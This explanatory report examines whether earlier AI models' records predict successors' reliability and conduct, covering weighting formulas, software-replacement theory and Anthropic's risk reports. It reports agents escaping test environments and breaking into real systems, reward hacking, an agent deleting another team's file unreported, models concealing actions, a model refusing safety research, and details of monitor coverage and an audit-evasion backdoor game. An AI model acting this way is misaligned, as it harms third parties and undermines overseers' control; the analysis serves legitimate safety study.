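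Bin Tareaf and colleagues found details such as the version or access date for only half of the randomised trials that named a model, but for 83% of studies that compared several models. They searched only titles and abstracts, so they missed details given elsewhere. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers from leading journals, in which 96.9% gave the model version but only 50.9% gave the date of the queries. Without the date, a reader can't tell which system a name like "ChatGPT" referred to.

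Guidelines already exist for some kinds of study. CONSORT-AI, a reporting standard for clinical trials of AI, requires the version of the system, and TRIPOD-LLM covers language models in medical prediction. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that no existing guideline covers the most common kind of paper, in which researchers put a set of questions to an ordinary commercial model. They propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI and suggest that journals reject papers that omit any of three items:

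- the exact model version
- whether the claims concern the best models or a particular tier
- whether reasoning was on, if the model offers it

These three items would take about two sentences to report. They do not include the test date, although missing dates cause much of the uncertainty in the audit itself. A companion document instead requires the version and the date, and the researchers have not yet reconciled the two lists.

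Better labels help readers judge old evidence but don't update it. Iacono proposes that when a journal accepts a paper, the researchers add a note listing the models released since their tests and the conclusions those models might affect. If an important conclusion is likely to change, they would rerun a few cases, including the hardest and most safety-critical, on a newer model and publish the results as a dated addition to the original study. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model without starting again.

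Such updates can be inexpensive when most of the work is already done. Bean and colleagues already have the scenarios and the doctors' answers. They paid each participant £2.25 and collected 600 responses per group, with up to two from each person, so repeating one group with a newer model would require about £700 in payments, or about £1,400 with a new control group. Staff time and ethics approval would add to the cost. The researchers collected all 2,400 original responses in under eight weeks. If they repeated the work at that pace and soon posted a preprint, readers could have the new results while the model was still in use.

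## Does an earlier model's record carry over to its successor?

Suppose a model handled 990 of 1,000 claims correctly before its developer replaced it. Its successor has handled 50 claims so far and got 45 right. If the office uses only those 50 results, it estimates the successor's accuracy at 90%. If it adds the old results to the new ones, as though one model had produced them all, it gets 1,035 out of 1,050, or 98.6%. It can also count each old result as a tenth of a new one. The old record then adds the equivalent of 99 correct results out of 100, and the estimate is 144 out of 150, or 96%.

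*Carry-over* is the use of an earlier model's record as evidence about its successor. Anthropic relies on a form of it when it argues that a new model is probably safe because similar earlier ones gave no warning signs. With a weight w between 0 and 1 for each old result, the office's estimate is

(w × old successes + new successes) / (w × old tasks + new tasks)

The choice of w can determine whether staff or the successor handles the claims. If staff get 94% of claims right, the office leaves the claims with staff at w = 0 but gives them to the successor at w = 0.1 or w = 1. If the successor's true accuracy is 90%, handing over 500 claims a week causes 20 extra failures weekly.

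Carry-over can also make an office refuse a good model. Suppose the predecessor got only 800 of 1,000 claims right and the successor has got 48 of 50 right. If the office gives the predecessor's record full weight, it estimates the successor's accuracy at 80.8% and turns down a model that may well be better than its staff.

### How much weight an old record deserves

An earlier model's record can mislead the office about the new model because the earlier results were partly luck or because the two models differ. A longer record reduces the effect of luck but not the difference between the models. How much weight the office should give the old record depends on how much successive models usually differ.

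Suppose accuracy on the office's claims typically changes by τ between versions, and is as likely to fall as to rise (τ is the standard deviation of the change). With accuracy near 95%, a single result has a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. As a guide to the new model, the average of 1,000 old results has an expected squared error of 0.0475/1,000 + τ². The average of k new results has one of 0.0475/k. The two are equal when

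k = 0.0475 / (0.0475/1,000 + τ²)

The 1,000 old results are therefore worth k new ones, and the weight is k/1,000. For the model with 45 successes in 50 tasks, this gives:

| Typical change between versions | 1,000 old results are worth | Weight | Estimate for the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 new results | 1 | 98.6% |
| 0.5 points | 655 | 0.66 | 98.4% |
| 1 point | 322 | 0.32 | 97.8% |
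| 2 points | 106 | 0.11 | 96.1% |
| 5 points | 19 | 0.02 | 92.4% |
| 10 points | 5 | 0.005 | 90.8% |

A weight of one tenth is about right if versions typically differ by two points. In that case, a longer record adds little, because even a million old results would be only as informative as about 119 new ones.

τ is hard to estimate because an office would have to measure several replacements on its own claims, and most offices have been through only a few. The successor's first results also help show how large the change was. A successor that was still 99% accurate would get five or more of its first 50 claims wrong only about once in 7,000 times, so the office can't justify giving the earlier record full weight in this example. Even a typical change of two points looks too small given the observed drop of nine. An office that chose a weight in advance should lower it when the two records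 disagree this much.

### Replacing software with a system that is "thought to be better"

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. When a nuclear plant replaces the software that shuts down its reactor in an emergency, the old system may have years of records while the new one has none. Some regulators accept a comparison with the old system as part of the case for the new one. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as before.

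Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) put such arguments into mathematical form in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. The assessor states a confidence, c, that the new system fails no more often than the old one, and a belief about the old system, such as "I am 99% sure that it fails on at most one task in a thousand". Many sets of more detailed beliefs are consistent with these two statements. Littlewood and colleagues use the most pessimistic set to calculate the failure rate to expect from the new system after it passes n tests without a failure.

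In the simplest case, the old system's failure rate is exactly p and nobody has tested the new one. The new rate is at most p with probability c, and otherwise it could be as high as 1. The expected rate is therefore at most

c × p + (1 − c)

For p = 0.1% and c = 90%, this is about 10.1%. Almost all of it comes from the 10% doubt about the replacement, which more data on the old system cannot reduce.

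Tests of the new system reduce it quickly. The table gives the worst-case expected failure rate for an assessor who is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 0.1% of tasks:

| Tests passed without a failure | c = 90% | c = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.100% |

Ten clean tests remove most of the doubt, because a system that failed on nearly every task would not have passed them. More clean tests never bring the figure below 0.1%, because the assessor has said only that the old model's failure rate is at most 0.1% and the new model's is no higher, so both could be exactly 0.1%.

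To get below this floor, the assessor has to make a stronger claim about the old system, such as a 50% chance that it has no faults at all. Hardly anyone could defend such a claim about a language model. If it is accepted and c = 90%, 10,000 clean tests lower the figure to 0.0037%.

Littlewood and colleagues also consider an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one. They prove that starting with the old system's range of likely failure rates and updating it with the new system's tests gives too optimistic an answer, even though the method may seem cautious.

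Suppose the old system is equally likely to fail on 0.1% or 10% of tasks, and its replacement passes 50 tests. If the same odds apply to the replacement, passing the tests nearly rules out the 10% rate, and the expected failure rate drops to about 0.15%. Now suppose the replacement's bad case is a 2% failure rate instead of 10%. A system that fails on 2% of tasks passes 50 tests more than a third of the time, so passing them is much weaker evidence against the bad case. The expected failure rate is then about 0.63%, four times as high, although this replacement is never worse than the first.

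The shortcut's error can grow with more testing. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' cases, the old system's expected failure rate is about 0.1% and the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case figure is about three times the shortcut's figure.

The old record saves testing only if the assessor is very confident in the replacement. In that same case, a standard method that ignores the old system would need about 175,000 tests without a failure to support the same failure rate. In a similar case with c = 90%, the standard method would need about 40,000 tests to support a rate that takes 100,000 under the cautious method. The comparison is rough because the two methods express their results differently.

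### What could justify confidence in a replacement

A programmer who only fixes a known bug, or only adds a safety check around an unchanged system, has a fairly good argument that the new version is no worse. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that a more reliable component can make the whole system less reliable if the component's specification misdescribes what the system needs. Something similar happened in 2023, when GPT-4 began to add formatting marks to its code.

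A new AI model usually comes from new training, which can change its behaviour on any task. The office can therefore rarely rely on an earlier model's record on the grounds that the change was small and local. Its confidence has to come mainly from tests of the new model.

The tasks also have to stay the same. Littlewood and colleagues cite the inertial platform of the Ariane IV rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane V because they wrongly believed the new conditions would be no more demanding. An office can create the same problem by giving a new model harder claims because it expects more of the model.

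These results cover only systems that pass every test, so they are most relevant to rare and severe failures. For a model that has failed on five of 50 claims, the weighted estimate is more useful.

### New failures behind a higher average

A successor with a higher average can still fail on tasks that its predecessor handled well. Suppose accuracy rises from 85% to 90%. The new model fails on ten claims in every hundred, and the old model may have got any number of those ten right. If the two models' failures are independent, the new model fails on 8.5 claims per hundred that the old one got right, and gets 13.5 right that the old one got wrong.

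The new failures do more harm than one would expect from the average if the office arranged its work around the old model's strengths. If staff stopped checking car claims because the old model almost never got them wrong, new mistakes on car claims go straight to customers. To notice these mistakes, the office would have to compare the two models on each kind of claim, and it seldom has enough results for that.

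An updated model can become much less accurate on a single task, as GPT-4 did on prime numbers in 2023. Its average performance may not improve either. In Li and Li's simulations, most new models did not beat every earlier model, although few of them were direct successors.

Progress can also differ sharply between tasks that sound alike. Two tests from 2026 measure "research taste", or judgement about which research to do and how. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. The score depends on how much computing a model needs to match the best human expert on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 did as well as the experts with less than half the computing (a multiplier of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December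 2025.

In the other test, models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton collected 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had a clear preference. They estimate that other experts would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The 19 models they tested scored between about 41% and 60%, and guessing would score 50%. Only Claude Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly. Opus 5, which Anthropic released six weeks later, did not do better than chance.

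Even Fable 5's result may be partly luck, since about one model in twenty would fall outside a 95% margin by chance. But its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which suggests some real ability.

An office that expected models to improve on TASTE as they had on TasteVal would have trusted them too much. One likely reason is that experiments give a model results to learn from, while choosing between two proposals does not. An office therefore needs a separate carry-over weight for each kind of work, and it should be slow to apply a weight from easily checked tasks to tasks that depend on judgement.

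### Capability, reliability and conduct

An earlier model's record is most likely to carry over for *capability*, meaning what a model can do at its best. Developers work hard to raise capability, and the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps rising. An office can reasonably expect that, averaged over many tasks, the next model in a line will be at least as capable as the last.

A model's *reliability*, meaning how consistently it performs in ordinary work, doesn't follow directly from its capability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met its standard for an employee. Baig and colleagues found another kind of unreliability in some models, which changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage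 points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

A model's *conduct*, meaning whether it stays within what its user asked for and allowed, can change abruptly for better or worse. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA recounts the case in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

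OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted scope. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards that customers get. GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, did so in none. This is the developer's own test of a fault it already knew about and had strong reason to fix, so it doesn't show that conduct improved as much in other areas.

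SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a set of requests for help with evading screening. With the separate filters around the model switched off, earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

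Variants with the full safeguards refused throughout, so the fault probably never reached the public. But a tester who relied on GPT-6 Astra's record of refusals would have missed the fault. SecureBio sent its first findings only four days after getting access.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The security startup Gray Swan tests many models on the same tasks, which makes versions easier to compare. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

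Gray Swan tested 20 models. The figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and the two Claude models come from InternetUA:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
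| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen about ten weeks after Gemini 3.8 Flash. An office that applied the older model's cheating rate to Hydrogen would have expected it to cheat more than three times as often as it did. Gemini 4 Neon came out within a week of Hydrogen and cheated less than half as often.

Some of these differences are more certain than others. Results within a scenario tend to resemble each other, so the number of scenarios matters more than the number of runs. If each of the 25 scenarios counted as a single observation, the gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon would still be about five standard errors, but the gap between Hydrogen and Neon would be only about one.

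If conduct typically changed by 40 points between versions, an old record of any length would be worth fewer than two new results, according to the formula for k with the largest possible variance of 0.25 for each result. The falls from 62.8% to 18.6% on Gray Swan's test and from 48% to zero on OpenAI's were both more than 40 points. Two striking cases don't establish what is typical, but they give an office enough reason to start a new model's conduct record almost from scratch.

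The UK government's AI Security Institute uses a language model as a monitor to search its own test runs for cheating. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If a newer model cheats in ways that are harder to spot, some of its apparent improvement could be cheating that the monitor missed.

Test results and users' impressions can also disagree. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's test. But Mowshowitz, in a review based partly on users' reports, found it more intelligent than earlier models but poor at working out what users wanted. He also thought it very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, and listed reward hacking as a concern. A model could avoid clear violations in 25 scenarios and still drift from its instructions in longer, vaguer work. These complaints probably matter more to an office that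 gives vague instructions than to one that assigns well-defined tasks.

### What a developer's name is worth

Because a model's record becomes outdated so fast, an office might rely on the developer's record instead. Gray Swan's results give this some support, since the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Xu and colleagues also found that knowing a model's family helped a router choose between models.

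Littlewood and colleagues describe statistical models that safety engineers use, in the nuclear industry and others, to predict how reliable a new system will be. The models treat each system's failure rate as a random draw from a range that depends on the development process, so engineers can use data on past systems to estimate how good the process is and what to expect of the next system.

Suppose the accuracy of a developer's last eight models on the office's claims had a standard deviation of five points. The office then knows the developer's average to within about 1.8 points (5/√8), but the next model's accuracy will still typically differ from that average by about five points. Grading more replies from the old models would hardly improve the prediction. The developer's record gives the office a sensible starting estimate, about as precise as one from grading 20 of the new model's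 replies if its accuracy is around 95%.

Littlewood and colleagues object that this method requires detailed beliefs about how the systems' failure rates are related, which assessors can rarely justify. They also object that it assumes the systems are similar enough to count as products of one process. This second objection applies strongly to AI models, because developers change their training methods from one model to the next.

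A developer's name is also more informative for some companies than for others. On Gray Swan's test, the two OpenAI models in the table differ by 0.3 points and the three Google models by up to 55. But the two OpenAI models were released on the same day, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 48% on the company's own test shows that an OpenAI model behaved very differently a few months earlier.

A good reputation for one kind of behaviour does not extend to all kinds. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety tests. Three traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A developer known for strict refusals may therefore still sell a model that makes things up.

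### Cheap pseudonyms

A name can also support trust by giving its owner something to lose. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this incentive when people can change names freely, as on many websites. In their model, people from a large population meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Each person can see what the other has done under their current name, but anyone can drop a name and come back as a newcomer.

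If everyone trusted newcomers, cheating would always pay. A seller could keep a buyer's £50 without sending the goods, take a new name, and start again with full trust. To prevent this, taking a new name has to cost the seller at least as much as cheating brings in. If buyers are so wary of newcomers that a seller loses £60 of business by changing names, stealing £50 is not worthwhile.

Honest newcomers face the same distrust, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues". They prove that if people sometimes cheat by mistake, no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation. Entry fees would let members trust newcomers immediately, but would exclude people who have little to gain from joining. A system that gives each person only one name, free of charge, would avoid both problems.

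Anyone can modify a model with downloadable weights and publish it under a new name, or sell an app without saying which model it uses. If customers trusted every new name, these sellers would lose nothing by abandoning a name that had failed. Large developers can replace model names just as easily, as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The analogy is weaker for large developers because their company names are hard to replace. If Google retires a model with a bad reputation, customers still know who made it and can trust its next model less. But they first have to learn about the bad conduct, and InternetUA notes that most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own evaluations. A tracker that lists all of a developer's models side by side makes the company's name a better basis for trust, because an unpopular model's results stay visible after its successor is released.

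The analogy also fails because a new model name usually refers to a different system. In Friedman and Resnick's market, the ideal solution would be to attach a person's whole history to every name they use. Doing the same for AI models would mean carrying over every old result at full weight, which is wrong even when everyone knows which model came before. Dues also serve another purpose here. An office that starts a new model on claims that staff will check does so mainly to find out how good the model is, and would need to do so even if the developer could never change a name.

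Some model names stay the same when the system behind them changes. When OpenAI points "chat-latest" to a new version, customers who don't notice the change trust the new version as much as they trusted the old one, without testing it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that their method can detect a change of model behind an API from the answers to safety-test questions. An office that ran such a check regularly could find out when to start a new record, even if the provider hadn't announced the change.

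## How do deployment decisions rely on earlier models' performance?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before many people have used it. The developer has test results by then, but only earlier models can provide evidence of how a model behaves over months of real work. The insurance office can try a new model on a few claims, check the replies and stop if they are bad. But a developer worried about rare and very harmful failures may not get the chance to correct the first one.

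Anthropic explains in a series of risk reports how it deals with this problem. The reports are mainly about *misalignment*, roughly meaning that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend and would not accept. Part of the case for each model is the *continuity argument* that the new model is probably safe because Anthropic deployed similar earlier models and saw no warning signs.

### Four reports in ten months

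Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report in October on the risk of *sabotage* by Claude Opus 4. Sabotage here means a model misusing its access to an organisation's systems in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. The report relied partly on experience with the previous model, Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's staff and independent researchers had spent at least several person-years looking for dangerous goals in Sonnet 3.7 and had found no viable attempt at sabotage.

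Anthropic wrote the pilot report so that it could also apply to later models, and concluded that it covered Opus 4.1. The report did not cover Sonnet 4.5, which was more capable, or Haiku 4.5. Both models also showed more awareness that they were being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less informative. Anthropic had released both before it finished the report, so the assessment already left out two of its newest models when it was published.

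Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* makes the same kind of argument for Opus 4.6. Customers had used Opus 4.5 widely, sometimes for high-stakes work, and Anthropic would have expected to see signs if that model had been pursuing dangerous goals. Since the two models were similar in training and capability, Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have such goals either. It added that the argument was "not a fully general form of argument" and could not show in advance that all future models would be safe.

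Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Mythos Preview. The capability gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between earlier releases, so Anthropic gave the continuity argument less weight, though it still counted it as some evidence. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far and also as riskier than any earlier one.

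The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Experience with earlier models is now one of four grounds for believing that neither has severe, undetected misalignment that appears across many situations. The others are experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave, a review of how it trained the two models, and tests of their behaviour.

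| Report | Models assessed | Use of earlier models | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 | Partial reassurance from Sonnet 3.7 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Strong reassurance from Opus 4.5 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Less weight than before | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
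| August 2026 | Mythos 5, Model 2 | One of four grounds | Low |

On this scale, "low" means a higher risk than "very low". Anthropic raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On June 25, Anthropic (2026) had corrected the system card for Mythos 5, which describes its tests of the model, to make clear that the risk was "very low". Part of the change between June and August therefore came from what Anthropic had learned rather than from a new model. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August edition, the company's individual claims still add up to "very low", and Anthropic chose "low" to allow for greater uncertainty.

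### What the argument assumes

In February, Anthropic named the facts that its argument depended on:

- Anthropic had trained the earlier model in a similar way.
- The earlier model was not dramatically less capable.
- It had shown no significant early warning signs of consistent misaligned goals, although Anthropic could see a good deal of its use and many researchers had looked for such signs.

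The last of these is useful only if a misaligned model would have given itself away. A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model trained in this way has a dangerous hidden goal, and let d be the chance that people would have noticed signs of such a goal by now. If nobody has noticed any, the chance that the earlier model has a hidden goal falls to

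0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)

The successor either resembles its predecessor in having or lacking a hidden goal, or has a 10% chance of a hidden goal regardless of its predecessor. The last two columns show the successor's risk of a hidden goal when the chance of resemblance is 80% or 50%.

| Chance that people would have noticed (d) | Earlier model | Successor, 80% likely to resemble it | Successor, 50% likely to resemble it |
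|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 2.9% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 6.2% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 9.3% | 9.5% |

A clean record hardly changes the estimate of the successor's risk if people would probably have missed warning signs in the earlier model. If they would probably have seen them, most of the successor's risk comes from the possibility that it differs from its predecessor. More experience with the earlier model cannot reduce that part of the risk, just as more old results could not make up for a difference between versions when the office decided how much weight to give an old record.

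The numbers are only illustrative. Anthropic declined to give a precise probability in the pilot because it did not think people understood the possible routes to harm well enough to agree on one.

Anthropic also relies on the record of its whole line of models, none of which has shown signs of dangerous hidden goals after release. Its February list has 17 entries older than Opus 4.6, which is a small sample no matter how many conversations each model has had. If each new model had a 16% chance of having such a goal, and the goal were always detected, a run of 17 models without one would still happen about one time in twenty. Many of the 17 were also too weak to pursue a complicated plan, so their record is weak evidence about a model that could.

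### How similar successive models are

Training methods change even between models that Anthropic considers close. In February, Anthropic reported that it had scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success, "by a large factor". It had also changed the part of its training meant to give the model a good character. As evidence that the larger scale had done no harm, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 cheated on tasks about as often as earlier models, except when operating a computer through its screen, where it was moderately more overeager.

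That observation comes from Opus 4.6, so it would be equally good evidence without any record for Opus 4.5. The more Anthropic has to test whether two models are similar, the less it relies on the earlier model's record.

Capabilities can also change a lot from one model to the next. For the pilot, Anthropic compared Opus 4 with Sonnet 3.7 in a simple game about evading audits. To win, the model must insert a harmful "backdoor" in at least one of its answers, but never in an answer that somebody audits. In one version, the audited requests look like tests and the others look like messages from real users. With 5,000 requests, Sonnet 3.7 won 6.3% of the games and Opus 4 won 75.3%.

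In other tests of deception, Opus 4 succeeded more often than Sonnet 3.7 under some conditions and less often under others. One test gave each model an ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete without making a monitoring model suspicious. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in 11% of attempts and Opus 4 in none, because Opus 4 kept mentioning the side task in its reasoning. When the models didn't write out their reasoning, Sonnet 3.7 again succeeded in 11% of attempts and Opus 4 in 17%.

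Anthropic considered Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 similar enough for experience with Sonnet 3.7 to be informative. That may be right overall, but anyone who had used Sonnet 3.7's record to predict whether Opus 4 could tell tests from real use would have been badly wrong. Anthropic noted that the two kinds of message in that game were easy to tell apart, so the 75.3% figure probably overstates what Opus 4 could have done in practice.

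Experiments on older models also become outdated. Anthropic has deliberately trained misaligned models and found that small changes to its normal training do not readily produce a model that hides a consistent goal. In April, Anthropic wrote that it was much less confident in applying this result to Mythos Preview, because that model was much more capable than the Sonnet 4 models used in the research.

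### Would anyone have noticed?

A model with a hidden goal might avoid acting on it while it risked being caught. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that such a model could behave well for many months after release, and that its good behaviour would prove little. Anthropic thought this scenario very unlikely at current levels of capability, because it expected less careful models to come first and fail visibly.

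Frequent releases make this problem harder. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 just 73 days after Opus 4.5, so the most relevant earlier record, that of Opus 4.5, covered about ten weeks of public use. Older models have longer records but are less similar to the new one.

In April, Anthropic gave a different reason for trusting the earlier record. It argued that Opus 4.6 and its predecessors could not reliably hide a consistent goal while so many people were using them. The August edition makes this its first claim, stating that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning they probably can't get around Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. Mowshowitz agrees that this is probably true for now, but expects it to become less true over time. If the claim were false, many of Anthropic's other claims would fail too, as the company acknowledges.

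Even if a misaligned model left evidence, someone would still have to find it. In early 2026, an AI supervisor monitored how more than 90% of Anthropic's employees used Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The supervisor ran on at least 10% of code edits and commands, and caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks in a test. If it ran on 10% of actions and judged each one alone, it would have about a 9% chance of catching one isolated harmful edit and about a 61% chance of catching at least one of ten. The real chances are higher because the supervisor also looks at earlier actions in the same session.

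An alert does not guarantee that a person looks at the case. The supervisor produced about 10,000 alerts a week. A second model removed common false alarms, and a researcher read summaries of the remaining alerts and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had tested the supervisor but not the second model. Anthropic also relied on security software, reports from staff and customers, and outside researchers, so these percentages cover only one of the ways it could notice a problem.

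The supervisor was Opus 4.5. Anthropic also used it and earlier models to run and score some of its tests of Opus 4.6. Anthropic trusted these models mainly because people had spent dozens of hours checking their output, but also because Opus 4.5 had behaved as expected since its release. Opus 4.5's record therefore supported the case for Opus 4.6 through both the supervision and the tests, and a hidden fault in Opus 4.5 could have weakened both.

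### The incident that nobody saw for seven months

Events later in 2026 tested whether Anthropic would notice a serious problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

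Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while preparing material for outside reviewers, the company found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic therefore did not know about this case when it released Opus 4.6 in February, or when it counted that model's record in favour of Mythos Preview in April. By the time it found the case, it had also released three newer Opus models.

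The case is stronger evidence about Anthropic's ability to notice problems than about Claude's goals, because a model that believes it is attacking a simulated network may be doing just what its instructions ask. Anthropic's argument depends on somebody seeing the signs in time to affect the next release, and in this case nobody did for about seven months. Mowshowitz makes the same objection to the August edition, asking whether Anthropic would notice a serious problem when it had overlooked these incidents for so long.

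Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This makes it less likely that many more exist, although the search relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by Claude.

The UK's AI Security Institute found more direct evidence of misconduct when it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. This time, the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The model was running without the security safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models.

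The institute reported this on August 4. Anthropic published its assessment of the model's behaviour eighty days later, on October 23, and had released Opus 5.5 in the meantime. Detailed evidence about how one model behaves can therefore be published after its developer has decided to release the next.

### What counts as a warning sign

Opus 4.6 sometimes sent emails without permission in order to complete a task, and in internal use it aggressively sought login credentials. In February, Anthropic explained these actions as attempts to finish the assigned work, not as signs of a hidden goal. Whether such cases break the continuity argument depends on what Anthropic is looking for. On this reading, the record contained faults but no signs that the model was hiding a goal.

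The distinction is reasonable, because a model that oversteps to finish its task will usually do so openly, where people can correct it. But it also makes the argument hard to refute. Almost any misconduct helps with some task, so a company could explain each new case as an attempt to finish a task and still call the record clean. In April, Anthropic reported rare cases in which earlier versions of Mythos Preview had actively concealed their actions, but still concluded that the model probably had no dangerous goal that persisted across situations.

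Overeager models can also do serious harm without any hidden goal. Mowshowitz criticises the August edition for focusing on intentional harm. He cites OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test, and considers most of the harm they did incidental.

Earlier models' records may be better evidence of how well pre-release tests work than of how the next model will behave. Anthropic found that the problems it saw after releasing its models had generally also shown up in testing. Sonnet 3.7, for example, sometimes wrote programs that passed a test without solving the problem, both before and after release. The closest thing to an exception was Opus 4.5's refusal to help with some safety research, which the AI Security Institute noticed before release but Anthropic did not.

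If tests have predicted how several earlier models behaved after release, good results for a new model deserve more trust. This holds even if the new model behaves differently from the earlier ones, provided the tests still predict behaviour. They may not if newer models get better at recognising tests.

### When a new model needs a new assessment

In the pilot, Anthropic turned these assumptions into conditions that people could check. It listed 13 claims that its conclusion depended on, each with an example of something that would cast doubt on it. Five of them are:

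| Claim | What would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has checked every widely used model for misalignment | Broad use of a newly fine-tuned model (one with additional training), apart from very small changes |
| The checks still work at the new model's level of ability | An improvement in reasoning worth at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace |
| Tests would detect skill at deception | A new method that lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on any sabotage test |
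| Progress is gradual | Five times as many reinforcement-learning attempts, or a gain equivalent to five times the computing power in the first stage of training |
| People can see what the model does | A use that could lead to sabotage and that fewer than 25 technical staff can meaningfully observe |

The limit on training is looser than the limit on reasoning because it compares each model with the last one the report covered. Two successors could each use four times as many attempts as the model before them without exceeding it, so the second could use sixteen times as many as the original. The limit on reasoning always counts from Opus 4, which prevents small steps from adding up to a large increase. Opus models have arrived about every ten weeks on average, so if reasoning had kept improving at its early-2025 pace, the second model after Opus 4 would already have passed the three-month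 limit.

"Very small changes" are those made by additional training that uses less than 5% of the computing power of the original fine-tuning and that Anthropic does not expect to change the model's alignment. The second requirement matters more, because Anthropic also says that small amounts of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour significantly. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update had looked good in most of the company's tests.

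Anthropic applied the list to Opus 4.1 as an example. It ran a shorter set of tests and found no major new concerns. For six of the 13 claims, it stated only that the new model changed nothing. This took much less work than a full assessment. For Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic judged that the report would need at least minor revisions.

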